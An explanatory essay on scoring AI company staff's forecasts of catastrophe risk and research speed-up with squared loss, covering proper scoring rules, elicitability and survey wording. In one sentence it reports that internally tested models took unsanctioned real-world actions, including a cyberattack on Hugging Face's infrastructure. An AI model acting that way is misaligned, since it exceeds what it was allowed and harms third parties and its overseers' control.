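# Squared-loss scoring of AI company staff's risk forecasts: when it elicits the posterior mean and when it fails

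## What AI company staff are asked to forecast, and the terms needed

Companies that build advanced AI systems sometimes ask their own employees to forecast how dangerous those systems are, or how much the systems speed up research. Outside evaluators ask the same people similar questions. Squared-loss scoring is one way to reward accuracy in these forecasts. Once the outcome is known, the forecaster receives a penalty proportional to the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome. A forecaster who cares only about the expected penalty does best by reporting the mean of their own beliefs about the outcome, but employees of an AI company may care about many other things.

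AI company staff are mostly asked whether a given model will contribute to a catastrophe before the end of 2028, and by what factor AI speeds up their work. The employee who answers is the respondent. The surveyor is whoever asks the question and uses the answer, which may be the company itself, an outside evaluator or a regulator. X is the quantity the surveyor wants to know. For the catastrophe question, X is 1 if the model contributes to a catastrophe by that date and 0 if it does not. For the speed-up question, X is a factor such as 1.5 or 3. The number the respondent writes down is r.

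### Why anyone asks the staff

AI company employees see models that outsiders do not, because companies use new models internally before release and never release some of them. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), 17 of the 25 researchers interviewed expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use. Employees are also the first to hear when something goes wrong. Fortune (2026) reported that models being tested internally at Anthropic and OpenAI had taken unsanctioned actions in the real world, including a cyberattack on the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company.

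An outsider can ask for the underlying data instead, but even a cooperative company limits what it will share and what it will let others publish. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier AI models, spent August to October 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR did not try the unreleased models itself. METR relied partly on employee surveys and on interviews with staff, roughly 15 of them according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

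A published risk assessment can depend heavily on staff answers. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, that conclusion rested primarily on an internal survey of 16 employees, because the model had already reached the ceiling of most of the company's tests of autonomous work. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tooling. Anthropic later gave internal survey results their own section in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document it published about the model's abilities and risks.

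These surveys seem to be unscored. METR's reviewers had the list of questions and a summary of how Anthropic followed up with some respondents, and their account mentions no later check of the answers against events and no reward for accuracy. But it covers only one survey, and a company could well score the answers privately. The internal data that METR saw included "forecasts of a future model's metrics", according to a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anyone who holds such forecasts can score them once the model exists.

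Companies have scored employees' forecasts before. In the 2000s Google ran an internal prediction market called Prophit, where each bet was a forecast and employees lost their stake if it was wrong. About 20% of all Google employees placed bets over three years, according to Asterisk's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google*, and the organisers announced winners and presented statistics on the market's accuracy. AI company staff could now have their beliefs scored on public betting sites such as Polymarket and Kalshi, where bets on one OpenAI model reached nearly $10 million. However, Drew's *When Will We Reach AGI* describes companies scrambling to stop employees from betting on confidential information.

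People with access to information can still be poor forecasters. After running its own trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity, METR doubts that respondents are well calibrated when they estimate the effect of AI on their work. Scoring may push respondents to think harder, but the squared-loss rule is only claimed to make them report their beliefs honestly, and those beliefs can still be badly wrong.

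### Fixing the quantity

The question "By what factor does AI speed up your work?" is ambiguous. A programmer might use AI to finish a task in one hour instead of four, but would not have done the task without AI. The task went four times faster, yet the value gained is small. In a May 2026 survey of technical workers, METR (2026) therefore asked separately about speed, meaning how long tasks take, and value, meaning what the respondent, their team or their leadership would find valuable. It also asked respondents to forecast the value multiplier for March 2027.

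A factor for one person's work also differs from a factor for the company. When Anthropic published a fourfold productivity figure for Claude Mythos Preview, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called its meaning unclear and offered one reading, that Anthropic would be indifferent between having its AI systems and having every technical employee magically work four hours for each hour they work now. Different readings can give very different numbers. Anthropic staff voting in informal polls in October 2026 put the speed-up of their own work at about 12 times on average, Brinsa reports, while most of the METR team judged that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Both figures could be right, because they measure different things. A surveyor who means to score the answers has to specify which factor the question is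 about and how someone will eventually measure it.

### Degrees of belief

In these forecasts, a probability is a degree of belief. If a respondent puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10%, they regard it as about as likely as drawing the only red ball from an urn of ten. They would also think ten cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the catastrophe occurs, leaving aside what money would be worth afterwards. The 10% depends on the respondent's information, so two employees who know different things can hold different probabilities for the same event without either having made a mistake.

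Some survey percentages are shares of people, not probabilities of this kind. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. If "expect" means "think more likely than not", the figure would be the same whether each of those people was 51% sure or 99% sure.

Coarse answer options also hide beliefs. In the survey behind Anthropic's February report, the lowest answer to the crucial question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so respondents at 2% and 45% would tick the same box. METR recommended adding an option for very low probabilities or letting people write any percentage. Squared-error scoring requires a written percentage, since the calculation takes a single number r.

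When a quantity has many possible values, a respondent's belief about it is a distribution, which gives each value a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 100%. For example, a respondent might think there is a 25% chance that AI does not speed up their work at all (X = 1), a 50% chance that it doubles their speed (X = 2) and a 25% chance that it quadruples it (X = 4). Real beliefs also cover the values in between, but three are enough to show the arithmetic.

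The mean of a distribution is the average of its values, each weighted by its probability. Here the mean of the respondent's distribution, written μ, is 0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 = 2.25. In this simplified case, the respondent has ruled out 2.25 as the true factor.

For a yes-or-no event, X is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so μ = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. The mean of the respondent's beliefs is their probability of the event, which is why one theory can cover both the catastrophe question and the speed-up question.

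Replacing a distribution with one number loses information that can matter. Brinsa gives an example from August 2026, when Anthropic's public risk report described a significant speed-up of the company's research, though less than 2x. METR also read a confidential version, which contained something closer to a distribution. Its central estimate was slightly below 2x, and Anthropic saw more risk of having overestimated the speed-up than underestimated it, but still considered a true value above 2x plausible.

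### Taking in evidence

The respondent's probability before seeing a piece of evidence is the prior, and the probability after seeing it is the posterior. Bayes' rule converts the prior into the posterior, and the calculation is easiest in odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false.

Suppose a respondent starts with a prior of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, that a model will contribute to a catastrophe by the date in the question. (The figure is chosen for easy arithmetic, but it is not far-fetched, since TechSpot reported an Anthropic employee's estimate of more than 10% that AI could kill all humans within a decade.) The respondent then learns that during an internal test the model did something its instructions ruled out. They judge that they would be three times as likely to hear of such an incident if the catastrophe is going to happen as they would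 be if it is not. They therefore multiply the odds by three, which gives 3 to 9, or a probability of 25%.

Counting cases gives the same answer. In 1,000 hypothetical situations that look alike before the evidence arrives, the catastrophe is coming in 100 and not in the other 900. If an incident of this kind comes to light in 60% of the first group and 20% of the second, a ratio of three to one, then it comes to light in 60 situations where the catastrophe is coming and 180 where it is not. A respondent who has heard of the incident is in one of those 240 situations, and the catastrophe is coming in 60 of them, or 25%.

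In the remaining 760 situations, a respondent watches the same test and sees nothing go wrong. The catastrophe is coming in 40 of these, or about 5%. So an employee who saw the test ends up at 25% or 5%, depending on what happened, while an outsider with the same starting point stays at 10%.

An employee's forecast can be useful even when the company will not release the evidence behind it. Suppose a surveyor shares the employee's 10% prior and receives a report of 25%. The odds have tripled, so the surveyor can infer that the employee's evidence favours the risk by three to one, without learning what that evidence was. This works only if the employee really believes 25%. If they soften the report to 15%, the surveyor will infer that the evidence favours the risk by only about 1.6 to one.

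The same procedure works on a whole distribution. The earlier respondent, who put probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25% on speed-ups of 1, 2 and 4, learns that a project on which everyone used AI heavily still finished on its old schedule. They judge this three times as likely if the true factor is 1 as if it is 2 or 4. Tripling the first weight gives 75, 50 and 25, which rescale to 50%, 33% and 17%, and the mean falls from 2.25 to about 1.83. The new mean is the posterior mean, the average value of X under the respondent's beliefs after they have taken in their evidence, written μ from here on.

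### Resolution and the score

A forecast can be scored only at its resolution, the moment when somebody observes X. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared forecasts of how AI systems would do on several benchmarks in 2025 with the eventual results. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. On Cybench, the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

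Even a benchmark result can be revised after it is published. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, the median forecast was 60%. Epoch AI first reported the result as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%. The correction doubled the forecast's error from 6.3 to 12.6 points and quadrupled its squared error from about 40 to about 159. A respondent with money at stake would want to know in advance which source will settle the question and on what date. A question about catastrophe by the end of 2028 must define just as carefully what counts as a catastrophe and what counts as contributing to one.

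The squared loss is (X − r)², where X is the outcome and r is the number the respondent wrote. If the respondent whose posterior for the catastrophe is 25% writes 0.25, the loss is 0.75², or about 0.56, if the catastrophe happens (X = 1) and 0.25², or about 0.06, if it does not (X = 0). If they instead write 0.10, their probability before they heard of the incident, the loss is 0.81 if the catastrophe happens and 0.01 if it does not.

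The lower number scores slightly better in the case the respondent thinks three times as likely, and much worse in the other. A manager might also prefer the lower number, and the respondent may know this. The surveyor doesn't know about the incident and sees only the number the respondent wrote. Does scoring by squared error make that number equal the mean of the respondent's beliefs?

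## Why squared loss rewards reporting the posterior mean

Squared loss rewards reporting the posterior mean as long as the respondent cares only about the expected score. A yes-or-no question shows why. Suppose that, given all their evidence, a respondent puts the probability that a model will contribute to a catastrophe by the end of 2028 at 4%.

### A belief of 4%, by hand

The respondent may write any number r between 0 and 1. By their own lights there is a 4% chance that the loss will be (1 − r)² and a 96% chance that it will be r². The expected loss weights each of these by its probability:

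0.04 × (1 − r)² + 0.96 × r²

| Report | Loss if the catastrophe happens | Loss if it does not | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.0400 |
| 1% | 0.9801 | 0.0001 | 0.0393 |
| 4% | 0.9216 | 0.0016 | 0.0384 |
| 10% | 0.8100 | 0.0100 | 0.0420 |
| 25% | 0.5625 | 0.0625 | 0.0825 |

Of these five reports, 4% has the smallest expected loss. For any report r, the expected loss expands to 0.04 − 0.08r + r², which equals 0.0384 + (r − 0.04)². The first term doesn't depend on r, and the second is zero when r is 0.04 and positive otherwise, so 4% is the unique best report. For a general probability p, the same steps give an expected loss of p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

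### The proof for any quantity

The argument for a quantity with many possible values, such as a speed-up factor, starts by splitting the error in two at the mean μ of the respondent's beliefs:

X − r = (X − μ) + (μ − r)

Squaring both sides gives

(X − r)² = (X − μ)² + 2(μ − r)(X − μ) + (μ − r)²

Now average each part over the respondent's beliefs about X. The factor 2(μ − r) is a fixed number, because the respondent knows both μ and r when writing the answer. The average of X − μ is zero, because μ is the average of X. The middle part therefore vanishes. The average of (X − μ)² is the variance of X, written Var(X), a standard measure of how spread out the beliefs are. Writing E for the average, or expectation, this leaves

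E[(X − r)²] = Var(X) + (μ − r)²

Only (μ − r)² depends on the report, and it is smallest, at zero, when r = μ.

The earlier respondent's posterior puts probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 on speed-ups of 1, 2 and 4, so its mean is about 1.83 and its variance about 1.14. If they report the mean, their expected loss equals the variance. Rounding up to 2 raises the expected loss to 1.17, and reporting 1, the value they think most likely, raises it to 1.83.

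The variance is the part of the expected loss that comes from not knowing X. A respondent can lower it by learning more about X, but not by changing the forecast.

The proof needs a finite variance, which a yes-or-no event always has but a belief about a speed-up factor may not. If a respondent thinks the chance of a factor above x is 1/x² for every x above 1, their mean is 2 but their variance is infinite. Every report then has an infinite expected loss, so no report is better than any other. Brehmer (2017), in *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management*, shows that a modified score needs only a finite mean. For squared loss, the modification amounts to subtracting X², which the respondent cannot influence. This leaves r² − 2rX, whose expected value, r² − 2rμ, is still smallest at r = μ. A surveyor could also cap the factor.

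### Scores that fail the test

A scoring rule is proper if no report gives a respondent a better expected score than their true belief, and strictly proper if every other report gives a worse one. A rule that gives everyone the same score whatever they report is proper but not strictly proper, since respondents neither gain nor lose by being honest.

Many natural-looking scoring rules are not proper. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) gives the example of paying a weather forecaster an amount equal to the probability they assigned to whatever happened. A forecaster who believes 70% sun, 20% cloud and 10% rain expects 0.54 from the honest forecast but 0.70 from claiming to be certain of sun.

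This rule would work very badly for rare disasters, because anyone who believes the probability is below 50% would do best by reporting zero. The respondent who believes 4% would expect 0.9232 from reporting honestly and 0.96 from reporting zero. For a yes-or-no event, paying this way is equivalent to charging the absolute difference between r and X, a loss that in general elicits the median of the respondent's beliefs.

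### Brier, de Finetti and Savage

The squared score comes from weather forecasting. Glenn Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, where people had long argued about how to grade forecasts. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), he complained that forecasters who knew the grading system were tempted to engage in "hedging" or "playing the system", and to predict something other than what they thought would occur. He wanted a scheme that would "influence the forecaster in no undesirable way".

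Brier's score adds up the squared errors for every category. With two categories, rain and no rain, it is exactly twice the loss used here and runs from 0 to 2. Brier illustrated it with ten actual forecasts, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. The forecasts scored 0.19. Forecasting a 30% chance of rain every time would have scored 0.42, and forecasting 20% every time would have scored 0.44. The difference of 0.02 is twice (0.3 − 0.2)², which is the (μ − r)² term from the proof with the frequency of rain in place of the mean of someone's beliefs.

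Brier's mathematics concerned frequencies. He expected forecasters to learn from "a little experience" with the score that they would also do best by stating their honest probability on each occasion. Colleagues had used the score for several months on six-hour rain forecasts, and some had objected. Brier attributed most of the objections to misunderstanding, or to disappointment at how seldom anyone could predict rain with confidence.

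Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician who held that all probabilities are degrees of belief, used the squared penalty to justify something more basic, that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. He imagined a person who must state forecasts for several quantities and is penalized by the total squared error. He proved that if no other set of forecasts would receive a smaller penalty in every possible outcome, the person's forecasts fit a single probability distribution.

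The American statistician Leonard Savage argued with de Finetti over such matters for at least ten years. His paper on eliciting personal probabilities and expectations appeared in December 1971, a month after his death. Nine of its ten sections are mathematical, and the tenth discusses practical difficulties. *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について* (Sono, 2006), a Japanese commentary on the tenth section, quotes much of it in English. In that section, Savage names Brier's article as the earliest known reference to proper scoring rules.

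### Which other losses elicit the mean

Savage's main theorem, which Neyman presents with pictures, reduces finding strictly proper scores to drawing curves. For a yes-or-no question, flipping the sign of the squared loss makes higher scores better, and an honest respondent with probability p then expects a score of −p(1 − p). Plotted against p, this expected score falls from 0 to −0.25 at p = 50%, where the respondent is least sure, then rises back to 0. The curve is strictly convex, meaning that it bends upward everywhere, so a tangent line lies below it except at the point where they touch.

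The tangent to the curve at the report r has height −(1 − r)² at 1 on the horizontal axis, which is the score if the event happens. Its height at 0 is −r², the score if the event does not happen. A respondent who believes the event has probability p but reports r expects a score equal to the tangent's height at p. The tangent lies below the curve everywhere except at r, so the expected score is highest when r = p. Savage proved that any strictly convex curve yields a strictly proper score in this way, and that every strictly proper score comes from such a curve.

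The vertical gap between the curve and the line is called the Bregman divergence. It is the amount a respondent expects to lose by reporting r when they believe p. For a curve G it equals

G(p) − G(r) − G′(r)(p − r)

where G′(r) is the slope of the curve at r. If G(x) = x², the formula reduces to (p − r)².

Replacing p in this formula with the outcome X gives a Bregman loss, which applies to speed-up factors as well as yes-or-no events. For any strictly convex G, a respondent minimises the expected Bregman loss by reporting the mean. Banerjee, Guo and Wang proved the converse in *On the optimality of conditional expectation as a Bregman predictor* (2005): under mild conditions, if reporting the mean minimises the expected loss for every distribution of X, the loss must be a Bregman loss. Schervish gave a different description of the proper scores for probabilities in 1989, and *Accuracy,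 Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) extends it to estimates of quantities in general.

The surveyor can choose among many losses that make honest reporting optimal, but they penalize dishonest reports differently. The best-known alternative to squared loss is the logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability the respondent gave to what happened. Under squared loss, a respondent who believes 4% raises their expected loss by the same amount whether they report 1% or 7%. Under the logarithmic score, reporting 1% raises it about three times as much as reporting 7%, and reporting zero exposes them to an infinite loss if the event happens. Neyman recommends the logarithmic score to anyone who needs to distinguish very low probabilities from extremely low ones, as surveyors asking about catastrophes do. But nobody can collect an infinite penalty. Squared loss on a yes-or-no question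 never exceeds 1, so the surveyor can state the maximum penalty in dollars beforehand.

### Best for the respondent, best for the surveyor

The optimal report for the respondent is the one with the best expected score. For the surveyor, who wants a number close to X and may never see the respondent's evidence, it is the number with the smallest mean squared error achievable from that evidence. The surveyor's optimum is called the minimum mean squared error (MMSE) estimate, or the MMSE report when the respondent submits it. If the surveyor would interpret the evidence as the respondent does, both optimal reports are the posterior mean.

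In the earlier example of 1,000 similar situations, 100 of them heading for catastrophe, an outsider who says 10% every time has a mean squared error of 0.090. An employee who reports 25% after hearing of an incident, and about 5% otherwise, reduces the error to about 0.083. If the employee softens the 25% to 15%, the error rises to about 0.085, and the surveyor loses a third of the benefit of asking an insider. Even if the employee had private reasons that made 15% the best number for them to report, 25% would still have been the best report for the surveyor.

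A surveyor who suspects softening can try to undo it by adjusting the answers. Savage, in passages Sono reproduces, thought it reasonable to temper the judgments of an expert known to be optimistic or pessimistic. But he warned that if the expert suspects this, "you and he may well be on the escalator to perdition", with the expert exaggerating to offset the correction and the surveyor correcting for the exaggeration.

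Honest respondents can also be wrong. Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021) show in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* that a forecaster who sincerely believes p when the true probability is θ has an expected score (p − θ)² below the best possible. Someone who sincerely says 4% when the true probability is 10% loses 0.0036 on average, the same as someone who knows it is 10% and writes 4%. A surveyor who sees only the scores cannot tell these two people apart.

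### How little a misreport costs

Suppose the surveyor pays a fixed sum minus b times the squared loss, where b is the payment scale in dollars. By the proof, a respondent who reports r instead of μ gives up b × (r − μ)² on average. These are the costs for a yes-or-no question when b is $1,000:

| Belief | Report | Average cost of the misreport |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | a tenth of a cent |
| 1% | 0 | $0.10 |
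| 4% | 2% | $0.40 |
| 4% | 0 | $1.60 |
| 25% | 15% | $10.00 |
| 25% | 0 | $62.50 |

An employee who thinks the chance of catastrophe is one in 25 but reports zero gives up, on average, the price of a cheap coffee. Smaller distortions cost even less, because halving the gap between the reported probability and the one the employee believes cuts the expected loss to a quarter.

The $1.60 is also an average, and the respondent never gains exactly that amount. With a fixed sum of $1,000, a respondent who reports zero receives $1,000 if there is no catastrophe and nothing if there is one. One who honestly reports 4% receives $998.40 or $78.40. Honesty therefore leaves them $1.60 poorer whenever there is no catastrophe, which is 24 times out of 25.

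The advantage of honest reporting is easier to notice when many questions are scored. Over 100 independent questions, each with a 4% true probability, the honest respondent expects to earn $160 more than someone who always reports zero. The honest respondent comes out ahead about 77% of the time, behind about 9% of the time, and ties the rest of the time. Surveyors don't have 100 independent questions to ask about catastrophes, but they could have that many about benchmark results.

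The incentive to think hard is about as weak. Neyman points out that the Bregman divergence also measures what new information is worth to a forecaster. In the example of the 1,000 situations, finding out whether an incident occurred is worth about $7 on average to an employee facing a $1,000 scale, which may be too little to justify ten minutes of their time.

Raising b strengthens the incentive to report honestly but also increases the possible loss. If a respondent believes the risk is 4%, b must be $62,500 for reporting zero to cost them $100 on average, and they then lose $57,600 if they report honestly and the catastrophe happens. Few people treat sums that large as they treat small change, so Savage hoped to rely on "small, or even purely symbolic, scoring-rule payments". A person who understands what a personal probability is, and sees that honesty serves them best, can ignore the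 details of the contract and report what they believe, as long as the stakes are large enough to hold their attention.

His argument is convincing when the respondent has no other stake in the answer, since even a dollar is then enough to favour honesty. But any other stake could easily outweigh a $1.60 incentive, and surveyors seldom offer even that much. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, remark that payments by proper scoring rule are rare outside experimental laboratories.

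The same b gives a much stronger incentive for a speed-up factor, because respondents can easily be off by more than 1. Someone who believes 3 and reports 2 gives up the full $1,000. A surveyor who scores both kinds of question should therefore set a separate b for each.

### The premises

The proof takes only a few lines of algebra, but it relies on six premises about the respondent and the question.

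1. **X is well defined, and someone observes it in time.** The respondent is minimising a loss they expect to bear. If nobody can say whether a catastrophe has occurred, or if the answer arrives when the payment can no longer matter to the respondent, there is no such loss to minimise.

2. **The respondent has one coherent distribution for X.** The middle part of the expansion vanishes only because μ and the average of X come from the same probabilities. For a respondent whose answers imply one distribution on Monday and another on Tuesday, μ is not a definite number.

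3. **The respondent values the expected score itself.** They must be indifferent between a certain loss of $10 and a 1% chance of losing $1,000. The proof finds the report with the smallest average loss, which need not be the report that a more cautious person prefers.

4. **Nothing else depends on the report.** Write V(r) for the outside stake, meaning whatever the respondent gains or loses from the report apart from the score. What they want to maximise is then V(r) − b × (r − μ)², leaving out the parts they cannot affect. The best report is sure to be μ only if V(r) is the same for every r.

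5. **The report does not change X.** The proof holds μ and Var(X) fixed while r varies. If a high forecast would lead the company to delay the model or add safeguards, the probability of catastrophe itself depends on what the respondent writes.

6. **The score is not relative to other people's.** The respondent's payment must depend on their own report and on X alone. As Witkowski and colleagues observe, most real forecasting contests rank the entrants and reward only those at the top, and an entrant can often improve their chance of winning by reporting something more extreme than they believe.

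## Mean, median and group average: which number is the "best estimate"

A request for a "best estimate" doesn't specify a particular number unless the surveyor also says how answers will be scored. Suppose a respondent puts probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 on speed-ups of 1, 2 and 4. Under squared loss, their best report is the mean, about 1.83. If the penalty is the absolute difference between report and outcome, any number from 1 to 2 is equally good. If there is a prize for naming the exact factor, their best report is 1. All of these answers are honest and based on the same belief.

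Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, argues that asking for a single-number forecast without specifying which kind, then grading it with an arbitrary score, is not meaningful. The surveyor should either announce the score beforehand or ask for a specific feature of the forecaster's belief, such as the mean, and use a score that fits it. Otherwise some people will give their mean, some their median and some the value they think most likely. Forecasters of inflation and output growth sometimes give both a single number and a full distribution, and when the two disagree, the single number tends to be more optimistic.

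### One belief, many best reports

Under absolute loss, a respondent does best by reporting the median. Raising the report slightly reduces the loss by that amount if X turns out to be higher and increases it by the same amount if X turns out to be lower. Raising it therefore lowers the expected loss as long as X is more likely to be above the report than below it, so the respondent should stop where the two chances are equal. If there is a prize only for an exact hit, the respondent should name the most likely value, the mode, because only the probability of the named value matters.

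Lambert, Pennock and Shoham (2008) introduced the word "elicitable" for a feature of a belief that some score makes uniquely best to report. The mean and the median are elicitable. The mode is elicitable when X can take only separate values, such as a number of incidents. Heinrich-Mertsching (2021) notes in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* that the exact-hit prize is essentially the only score that works for such counts. When X varies continuously, the chance of hitting the exact value is zero, and no score elicits the mode, according to Frongillo and Waggoner in *Recent Trends in Information Elicitation*. A surveyor can offer a prize for coming close, but then the best report depends on how close it must be to win.

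These differences can be very large for estimates of harm, which often have a long upper tail. Suppose a respondent forecasts the damage that criminals will do with a company's model next year. Their belief is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the damage follows a bell curve. The median is $1 million and the standard deviation of the natural logarithm, σ, is 2, so they are 95% sure that the damage will be between about $20,000 and $50 million. The mean of a lognormal belief is e^(σ²/2) times the median, and the mode is e^(−σ²) times the median. Here the mean is about $7.4 million and the mode is about $18,000.

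| How the surveyor scores the forecast | Best report |
|---|---|
| Squared error | $7.4 million (the mean) |
| Absolute error | $1 million (the median) |
| Prize for coming within $1 million | about $1 million |
| Prize for coming within $100,000 | about $100,000 |
| Prize for coming within $1,000 | about $18,000 (the mode) |
| Absolute error as a percentage of the outcome | about $18,000 |
| Absolute error as a percentage of the forecast | about $55 million |

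The last two rows follow from a result of Gneiting's. Dividing the error by the outcome has the same effect as giving small outcomes more weight before taking the median, and dividing by the forecast has the same effect as giving large outcomes more weight. A respondent with the same belief should therefore report $18,000 in the first case and $55 million in the second, so the divisor matters when a surveyor uses percentage error to score a damage figure or a speed-up factor. Error as a percentage of the outcome was the most widely used measure in three of the four business surveys that Gneiting tabulates.

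A mismatched score can also make a good forecaster look worse than a bad one. Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset's value. One forecaster knew the process that generated the values and always reported the true mean, another always said 5, and a third always said 0.05. Under squared error the informed forecaster won easily, averaging 5.07 against 7.61 for the one who always said 0.05. Under absolute error the one who always said 0.05 did slightly better, averaging 0.96 against 0.97. When error was measured as a percentage of the forecast, the one who always said 5 won. A company that graded its staff with a mismatched score could rely on its less informed forecasters.

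### Which number the surveyor needs

The mean is the right number for weighing costs against expected harm. A safeguard that costs $3 million and would prevent all of the damage is worth buying if the expected damage is $7.4 million, but a surveyor who had only the median of $1 million would turn it down. Means can also be added across risks to get the expected total, which for ten such risks is $74 million, whereas adding the ten medians gives $10 million.

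The mean depends heavily on outcomes the respondent may have hardly thought about. In the damage example, the worst 5% of outcomes contribute about 64% of the mean, and the worst 1%, those above roughly $105 million, contribute 37%. A respondent who leaves out that worst 1% will report $4.7 million. One who widens the log standard deviation from 2 to 2.5 will report about $23 million, with the median still at $1 million. Few people could tell by introspection which width describes their own belief, so two employees who broadly agree about a risk could easily report means that differ by a factor of three.

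The median is much steadier. It is also easy to ask for: the surveyor can use the wording in Kiefer's (2016) *Incentive-Compatible Elicitation of Quantiles* and ask at what value the respondent would be equally surprised to see the outcome land above or below. A surveyor who cares about the tail can also ask for the 90th percentile, the value that X has only a 10% chance of exceeding. The matching score penalizes each dollar of underestimate nine times as heavily as each dollar of overestimate, so the respondent in the example should report about $13 million. The surveyor can calculate a mean of $7.4 million from the median and the 90th percentile, but only by assuming that the belief is lognormal.

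A yes-or-no event leaves no such choice, since its median and mode are 0 or 1 and only the mean is informative.

### Uncertainty about a probability

Respondents may feel that they don't know the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose one of them thinks the company's safeguards are equally likely to work, in which case the risk is 0.1%, or to have a flaw nobody has found, in which case it is 20%. In 2,000 such situations, the safeguards work in 1,000, and one of those ends in catastrophe. In the other 1,000 the flaw is there, and 200 end in catastrophe. That makes 201 out of 2,000, or 10.05%, which is what the respondent should report under squared loss.

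The surveyor scores the report against whether the catastrophe happened, not against the "true risk", and the respondent's probability that it happens is 10.05%. That makes 10.05% the best report, even though the respondent is sure the risk is either 0.1% or 20%. With a payment scale of $1,000, reporting either of those numbers instead costs the respondent $9.90 on average.

A more tempting mistake is to report only the risk in the more likely case. If the respondent thinks there is a 60% chance that the safeguards work, the correct report falls only to 8.06%, but someone who reasons "the safeguards probably work, and if they do the risk is tiny" will write 0.1%. An honest person can easily make this mistake, especially if they take the safeguards for granted in their daily work.

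The surveyor also can't tell from the 10.05% whether the respondent has a specific flaw in mind that the company could look for, because a respondent who is quite sure that the risk is about 10% would report the same number. No scoring rule can fix this with a single event. Azrieli, Chambers and colleagues prove in *Elicitability* (2023) that one yes-or-no outcome can elicit the mean of an unknown rate and nothing else about it. Their example is a regulator that asks a drug company what fraction of patients a drug helps and can test the drug on just one patient.

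The surveyor can learn more by asking about two outcomes. Suppose the question concerns a lesser incident, such as a data leak, and the company releases the model in two separate products with the same unknown risk of a leak. The respondent who is torn evenly between 0.1% and 20% should put the chance that both products leak at 2.0%, because there is a 50% chance that the risk is 20%, and 20% of 20% is 4%. The respondent who is sure the risk is 10.05% should say 1.0%. Scoring the question about both products along with the question about one therefore elicits the variance of the respondent's beliefs about the risk.

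However, Azrieli and colleagues also show that no scoring rule based on a finite number of outcomes can elicit the median or the mode of those beliefs. A surveyor who asks for someone's "median estimate of the true risk" therefore can't score the answer with any amount of leak data. The surveyor can still ask respondents for the cases they have in mind and the weight they give each, as long as the answers go unscored.

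### The wording of a question on the LEAP panel

A survey of AI experts ran into a similar confusion between a probability and a share of people. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) presents forecasts from LEAP, a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. One question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), pointed out that the question then asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The institute presented the answers as probabilities, reporting that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance.

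A longer forum critique gives an example of how far apart those two things can be. One member of a 57-person panel believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. If progress is rapid, 49 panelists will say so, and if it isn't, 13 will still say it is. The critique puts this member's best answer at 35% under squared error and 20% under absolute error, but its arithmetic is slightly off. Its inputs give 37% and 23%, and the second figure matches the member's belief only by coincidence. According to the critique, the panel used squared error, so a member who believed 23% and answered the question as written should have reported a figure well above 23%.

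The institute corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It also defended asking about the vote, because people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, and a direct question about progress may then be impossible to score, while votes can still be counted. That is a fair reason, but the critique's main worry still stands because at least one panelist admitted answering the simpler question by mistake, and nobody knows how many others did. The critic recommends asking the direct question as well, even if nobody can score it.

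The choice between squared and absolute error is easy to remove by changing the question. *Beliefs*, a set of lecture slides, distinguishes asking what fraction of people made a choice from asking how likely it is that one person, picked at random, made it. The second is a yes-or-no question, so squared loss elicits a probability, which is 37% for the imagined panelist. That is still a forecast about the panel and may be far from the panelist's own view of AI progress.

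### From many reports to one number

The mean and median can differ widely within one person's belief, and also when a survey combines many people's reports into a headline figure. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment of humanity. The mean of the 1,321 answers was 16.2% and the median was 5%. Two other wordings, put to different respondents, gave means of 19.4% and 14.4%, with medians of 10% and 5% respectively.

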